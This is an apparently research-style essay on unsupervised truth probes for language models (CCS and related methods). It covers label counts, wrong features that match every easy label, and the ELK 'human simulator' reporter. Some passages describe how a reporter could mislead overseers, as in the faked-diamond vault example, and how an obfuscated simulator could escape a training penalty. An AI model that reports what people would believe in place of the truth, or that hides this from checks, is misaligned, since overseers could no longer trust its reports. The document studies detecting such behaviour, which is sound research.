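A few labels are also enough to train a supervised probe directly, so the search is worth running only if it improves on that probe. A simplified model shows how large the improvement could be. For each pair, take half the difference between the true and the false text. Suppose it consists of 1 along the truth direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of 4,096 directions. The simplest supervised probe averages these vectors over k labelled questions. Its accuracy on new questions is about

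Φ(1 / (0.3 × √(1 + 369/k)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of labels grows, but with ten labels there is still a lot of it.

CRC-TPC can use unlabelled pairs to reduce the noise, and in this model they are almost as useful as labelled ones. With 600 unlabelled pairs, a standard formula for principal components in many dimensions gives an accuracy of 99.5% once the orientation is right. Averaging 600 labelled pairs gives 99.6%.

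The last column of the table shows results with an added distracting feature, which has four times the variance of truth and agrees with the truth half of the time.

| Method | Accuracy if truth is most salient | Accuracy with a more salient distraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, no search | 71% | 67% |
| 30 labels, no search | 82% | 78% |
| 100 labels, no search | 94% | 90% |
| 300 labels, no search | 99% | 98% |
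| First component, oriented with 10 labels | 99% | 50% |
| Better of the first two components, chosen with 10 labels | 99% | 99% |

The search can therefore be as useful as hundreds of labels or worse than no search at all, depending on which feature is most salient. Using labels to choose among components removes this risk if truth is one of them, but using labels only for orientation does not.

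In real models, the room for such a gain depends on how well a supervised probe does with few labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained supervised probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. Their truth dataset pairs true sentences, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", with false ones, such as the same sentence with "Marine Corps". They tested each probe on kinds of facts absent from its training data.

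With few labels, every model was near chance. Wu and Wei fitted the error (one minus AUROC) with a curve that starts at 0.5 and falls towards a minimum that depends on the model. A probe that reads all layers needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to that minimum on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the halfway point is an AUROC of about 0.72, and the curve gives only about 0.55 at 32 labels.

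These figures probably overstate how many labels a CCS-style probe needs. The all-layer probe has almost thirty times as many weights as a linear probe on the last token, and the linear probe got close to its best result with fewer labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the linear probe did better than the all-layer probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei found that 32 labels gave nearly perfect results on some public safety datasets, often because the words alone revealed the label. An unsupervised search can improve those results very little.

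Restricting the classifier also reduces the need for labels. *CHAIR* (2025) describes a seven-parameter truthfulness classifier trained on 1 to 20 labelled TruthfulQA questions, using 50 random trials for each number of questions. With very few questions, many trials improved on the language model's own choices, but a sizeable group did much worse because the classifier had learned a rule that did not carry over to other questions. These failures became less common with more questions. Someone with only five labels gets one trial, so an average over trials would hide their risk of a bad result.

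A direct comparison would give CCS and a supervised probe the same 5, 10, 30 or 100 labels. Burns and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled pairs but trained their supervised probe on the full labelled training set. A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied the number of labels added to CCS. Wu and Wei's dataset would suit such an experiment because it already consists of pairs with one true and one false statement.

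The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning whole models instead of training probes. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained Llama-3 8B first on unreliable labels from a smaller model and then on correct ones. They priced correct labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10, and tested on five tasks how best to spend a fixed budget. Buying only unreliable labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024 on.

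An unsupervised probe also produces labels that are easy to obtain but unreliable, so these too are probably most useful when correct labels are scarce. But the smaller model had learned each task from 8,000 correct answers, so its errors probably didn't follow an unrelated feature. A CCS probe's errors may follow one, because it is trained without correct answers.

The range in which cheap labels help may also shrink as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they elicited most of it in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels. Mallen and Belrose consider this weak evidence because the models differ in more than size, but it is consistent with the drop from 8,200 labels to 240 in Wu and Wei's experiments. If a capable model needs only a few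 dozen correct labels, an unsupervised search would add little on questions that people can label.

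## Wrong features that agree with every trusted label

Some wrong features match the truth on every question people can check and differ from it only on questions they can't. One example is a feature that represents what most people believe, as long as the easy questions avoid common misconceptions. Other features might represent what a human evaluator would say, or the opinion of an expert the model simulates. Such a feature agrees with every easy label, so a = 1 in the earlier bound, M·aᵏ, and no number of easy labels can rule it out.

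### Two probes with perfect scores

Suppose 100 easy questions have trusted labels and 100 hard questions have none. One probe always returns the truth, and the other returns what people would believe. They agree on every easy question but disagree on 30 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Truth probe, right answers | Human-belief probe, right answers | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, labelled | 100 | 100 | 0 |
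| 100 hard, unlabelled | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The labels are equally likely under both probes, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between the two, whether there are 10 labels or 10,000. The CCS loss doesn't help either, because both probes can give opposite, confident probabilities to the two halves of every pair.

The labels can't distinguish the probes because they cover only easy questions, on which the probes all agree. If people could label a random sample of all 200 questions, 18 labels would have a 95% chance of including a question on which the probes disagree.

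### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 analysis around this failure. In their vault example, an AI system predicts what the camera will show, and an added component called the reporter answers questions about what is really happening. People train the reporter on simple cases they understand, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases.

The direct translator converts the system's internal representation into human terms. For example, if the system records what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the planned actions to infer what a person would conclude from them. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond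 is safe.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes. Mistakes make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces them. Suppose 2 of the 100 easy labels are wrong because of a common misconception. The human-belief probe then matches all 100 labels, while the truth probe matches only 98. If each probe gives its own answers a probability of 0.99, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favour of the human-belief probe by 99, so two make the odds 9,801 to 1. A thousand labels with the same error rate would contain 20 such mistakes, so collecting more labels would only make the wrong choice more certain.

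A linear probe has much less freedom than a reporter, because it can extract what a person would conclude only if the model has already computed that conclusion. How serious the danger is therefore depends on what models represent.

### Whose beliefs do models represent?

Models can represent a character's false belief separately from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely a belief is from a character's perspective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such an experiment with stories in which a character misses an important event. In the classic version, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. Probes could separately read where the character thinks the object is and where it really is. They also worked on tasks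 they weren't trained on.

A model may not need a separate feature for every person. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models represent groups of writers that differ in truthfulness. The BBC and the *New York Times* could form one group because they share many beliefs and a similar style. A feature that tracks what reliable writers say would agree with the truth on almost every easy question.

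What researchers call a truth direction may itself be a wrong feature that agrees with every trusted label. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier probes found in language models as consistency with most examples in the training data. A probe's accuracy can't distinguish such consistency from truth on questions that most writers get right.

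In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes a truth probe's scores. They wrote false statements that historical figures would have believed, 120 for each of 15 characters. One of Charles Darwin's was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They trained supervised probes on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, and scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

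After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character 98% of the time. But when a probe trained on easy labels scored the statements that the character would have believed, their scores rose by only 0.05. By comparison, the scores of false statements about historical atrocities and the people behind them rose by 0.28 in a version of the model that other training had made broadly misaligned. So the probe's scores did not simply follow the beliefs of whichever character the model was playing.

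The once-believed statements scored 0.43 on average after the role-play training, which implies about 0.38 before it. Even before the training, then, these false statements lay more than a third of the way from ordinary false statements to true ones. The probe may partly respond to how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have made it, or the historical statements may differ from the ordinary ones in some unrelated way. In either case, modern readers know these claims are false, so the experiment cannot distinguish the model's knowledge from what informed people now believe.

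### How many features resemble truth?

Collin Burns expects a model to contain only a few such features, while Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Burns argued in 2022 that when a model reads an arbitrary question, representing whether an answer is true, and perhaps whether a person would call it true, is much more useful than representing what Bill Gates would say, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns expected one to three bits of uncertainty to remain, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 1,024 candidates would not be very different. Repeated searches could find them, each looking for a consistent feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

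Huben, an early commenter on CCS, objected in 2022 that language models are very good at role-play. They might represent hundreds of viewpoints that disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority need not be right. Probes that get 29% of questions wrong would make these viewpoints even harder to tell apart. Huben accepted that the model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, but wanted experiments that showed this.

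Farquhar and colleagues cite their experiments with Alice in support of their view, but the probes in those experiments may have detected only whether two words matched. A count of belief features would therefore need better evidence.

Easy labels make the disagreement over the number of candidates matter less. Most viewpoints are wrong about something that people can check. A flat-earther, for example, is wrong about the shape of the Earth. Suppose a model represents 1,000 sets of beliefs besides the truth, of which 997 are wrong on at least 5% of easy questions and three are right on all of them. About 200 random easy labels would probably rule out the 997, but no number of easy labels would rule out the other three. Even if Burns is right and only two candidates exist, easy labels still cannot distinguish the truth from what a careful person would say.

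The number of candidates does matter to anyone who trusts only unanimous answers. If the truth probe is one of the candidates and makes no mistakes, every unanimous answer is right. The two probes in the example agree on 70 of the 100 hard questions, which settles those questions without any hard labels. But with ten rivals that each disagree with the truth on a different random 30% of the questions, only about three questions would have a unanimous answer.

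A wrong feature also need not represent anyone's beliefs. Suppose a model represents truth along a separate direction for each of 15 topics. Adding these directions together with any choice of signs gives a consistent feature, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such features. Labels on ten easy topics fix ten of the signs, which leaves 32 features that agree with every label but differ on the five hard topics. A direction shared by all topics would remove this ambiguity. Bao and colleagues found that not all models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one, which gives some support to Burns.

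It would be strong evidence for Burns if a search on neutral prompts found only a few belief features and one of them was right where people are confidently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues would have a stronger case if probes could read the beliefs of many groups from prompts that mention none of those groups. The story experiments don't settle this, since Burns already accepted that a model would represent a person's view if the prompt called for it. Burns also suspected that 2022 models represented roughly what a person would say and nothing more. If so, no experiment on them could have found a separate feature for the truth.

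### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns suggested a way to separate the last two candidates without labels. On a question that only a superhuman model could answer, a feature for what people would say should be near 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should be near 0% or 100%. The tester can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion, to avoid cases like the fake diamond, where people are confident and wrong.

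The CCS loss would even be lower for the right feature on such questions. A pair with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. If people have no opinion on 30% of the training questions, the human-belief feature therefore has a loss of at least 0.075, while a confident truth feature can have a loss close to zero.

This works only if a probe's output is near 50% when the feature it reads has no answer. The experiment in which Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements comes close to testing this. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics:

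½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

G stands for the scores on the mathematics solutions, P for those on the political statements, and μ for the average of each. Ideally, the political scores cluster near the middle and the value is close to 100%. Identical distributions give 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method tested scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages were equal, a value below 60% would mean that the political scores spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

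This is only indirect evidence against Burns's test, because a value judgement differs from a factual question that nobody can answer. But it shows that a confident score is weak evidence that the model knows something.

### What easy labels achieved in practice

Canavan and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether easy labels keep a probe tracking the truth. They used Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained to act as assistants. The easy labels came from the number comparisons mentioned earlier, and adding labels from other simple datasets made little difference in preliminary tests. They compared several ways of using these labels and the unlabelled hard questions.

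| Method | Use of the hard questions | Use of the easy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-label probe | none in training | supervised loss |
| Hybrid | CCS loss | supervised loss, added to the CCS loss with a weight |
| Consensus ensemble | many probes vote on the answers | none |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | principal components, in one version | weight of each probe |

The ensembles combined either random probes or the leading principal components, 128 or 256 at a time. In the consensus version, each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise. In the easy-weighted version, a probe's weight was proportional to

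exp((AUROC on the easy statements − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much as one at chance.

On school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, adding a professor's opinion to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods. The professor's stated answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

The table sorts the other results by method to make the gains from the combinations clearer. The LIAR and comment results come from prompts about factual accuracy and sexual explicitness. The command results are AUROCs for training sets with 99% or 100% safe sequences.

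| Test | Easy-label probe | Hybrid | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR (political claims) | followed political leaning more than accuracy | followed political leaning more than accuracy | only those built from principal components avoided this |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | followed toxicity about as much or more | followed toxicity about as much or more | followed toxicity about as much or more |
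| Malicious commands, 8B model | 0.67 | at most 0.75 | at most 0.75 |
| Malicious commands, 70B model | 0.87 | at most 0.75 | at most 0.75 |

The LIAR result for the easy-label probe is striking, because statements about numbers have no political leaning. A small calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose the probe puts a weight of 1 on truth and 0.3 on political leaning, and leaning is five times as strong in the activations for political claims. Truth then contributes 1 to the score and leaning contributes 1.5, so leaning decides whenever the two conflict. On the number statements, leaning contributes nothing and the probe can be right every time. The labels never penalize the stray weight, which may simply be left over from the start of training. (The model may also not know whether many of the claims are accurate, which would make any stray weight matter more.)

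Easy-weighted ensembles have the same problem. Two probes that both rank the easy statements perfectly get equal weights, however much they differ on hard questions. Where they disagree, the ensemble follows the one with larger scores, which is usually the probe that tracks the more salient feature. Canavan and colleagues tried to prevent this by scaling all the probes to the same variance, but that lowered accuracy on the problems with a professor's opinion.

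Adding the unsupervised loss can also hurt performance. On the malicious commands with the 70B model, the hybrid scored at least 0.12 below the probe trained on easy labels alone. A likely reason is the imbalance in the training set, which affects the CCS loss but not the easy labels.

These results probably overstate how well the unsupervised methods work. Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation of each fully unsupervised probe by its AUROC, and read activations from the layer where CCS had done best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Both choices used labels that a real application would not have. Even with this advantage, they conclude that combining methods helps only partly and not reliably. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, since nobody would have the right answers to the hard questions. A search for later work found no direct follow-up.

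### Labels from harder questions

The simplest remedy is to label a few hard questions. In the example with 100 hard questions, nine chosen at random have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of the 30 disputed questions. If a disputed question is chosen deliberately, one label is enough. Even if an easy label takes a minute and a hard one takes an expert a week, the hard label is a better use of time, because no number of easy labels can distinguish the wrong feature from the right one.

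Expert labels cannot settle which probe is right if the probes disagree only on questions that even the experts cannot check. Suppose experts can settle 60 of the hard questions and the probes agree on all 60. The labels can then rule out a feature that tracks what ordinary people believe, if those beliefs differ from the experts' answers, but not one that tracks what these experts would conclude.

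Christiano and colleagues examine this problem under increasingly ambitious ways of getting labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. That person might exploit one of 100 possible software flaws while an observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would be wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would still match every label.

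AI assistants could then help people understand more. But training a network to predict well may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science that people can follow, so the system could still contain knowledge that the assisted people lack. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "the diamond", and then people would not know how to use it to write a label.

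These counterexamples show only that better labels can fail in the worst case. A simulation of the thorough person affects a linear probe only if the model already has a feature the probe can read for that person's conclusions. Better labels may therefore help probes more than this analysis suggests, but nobody can confirm that from the labelled questions alone.

### Known human errors

Labels can also come from questions that people used to get wrong, such as the statements about Darwin's era. One of these is enough to rule out a probe for what people believed in 1882. But they cannot rule out a probe for what well-informed people believe today, because that probe gives the right answer to all of them.

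That requires errors that people corrected after the model's training data ended. A label on such an error is informative only if the model already represented the right answer. If the correction came from a new experiment that the model could not have predicted, the model's representation of the truth is wrong too, and the label counts against both probes.

Current human opinions are much easier to collect than corrections. Researchers could ask people about 20 of the hard questions, without assuming that their answers are right. In the example, the human-belief probe would match all 20 opinions, while the truth probe would have less than a 0.1% chance of doing so. This comparison identifies the human-belief probe without any truth labels. It does not show that the other probe is right, since a probe for almost anything else would also disagree with people. It also would not detect a probe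 that tracks the beliefs of a simulated expert who is better informed than the people surveyed.

Building this idea into training is harder. One could penalize a reporter for containing information that helps predict human answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter is a human simulator, obfuscated so that it doesn't help with the prediction tasks used for the penalty. A linear probe has little room for such obfuscation, so the objection is stronger against large reporters.

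### Varying the context

Some wrong features depend on the prompt, and easy questions can expose these. For example, we can ask whether 22 + 59 is 81, and add that a professor said 81 in half of the prompts and 82 in the other half. The professor's opinion is then right only half the time, so a handful of labels is enough to rule out a probe that follows it. The Quirky Models benchmark varies the name in the prompt for a similar reason. Canavan and colleagues used number statements that didn't mention a professor, so their labels could not rule out a probe that follows one.

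Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a related idea in fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator was fooled. The prompt described an evaluator who matched s. After training, they gave the model a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who could not be fooled (s = 0).

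Training with the descriptions lowered the average rate of false acceptances from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%, although the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs. The task was also easier than the human simulator problem, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1. Training therefore included many cases in which the truthful answer earned more. On questions where no available evaluator can spot the error, there would be no such cases to generalize from.

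Changing the prompt can also change what the model represents as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that context easily modifies a language model's beliefs and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt about a perfect evaluator may therefore make the model play its idea of a very careful person. Experimenters can randomize what a professor in the prompt says, but not what the most careful person would conclude about a given question, so varying the context can rule out a feature that tracks the professor's opinion without ruling out the human simulator.
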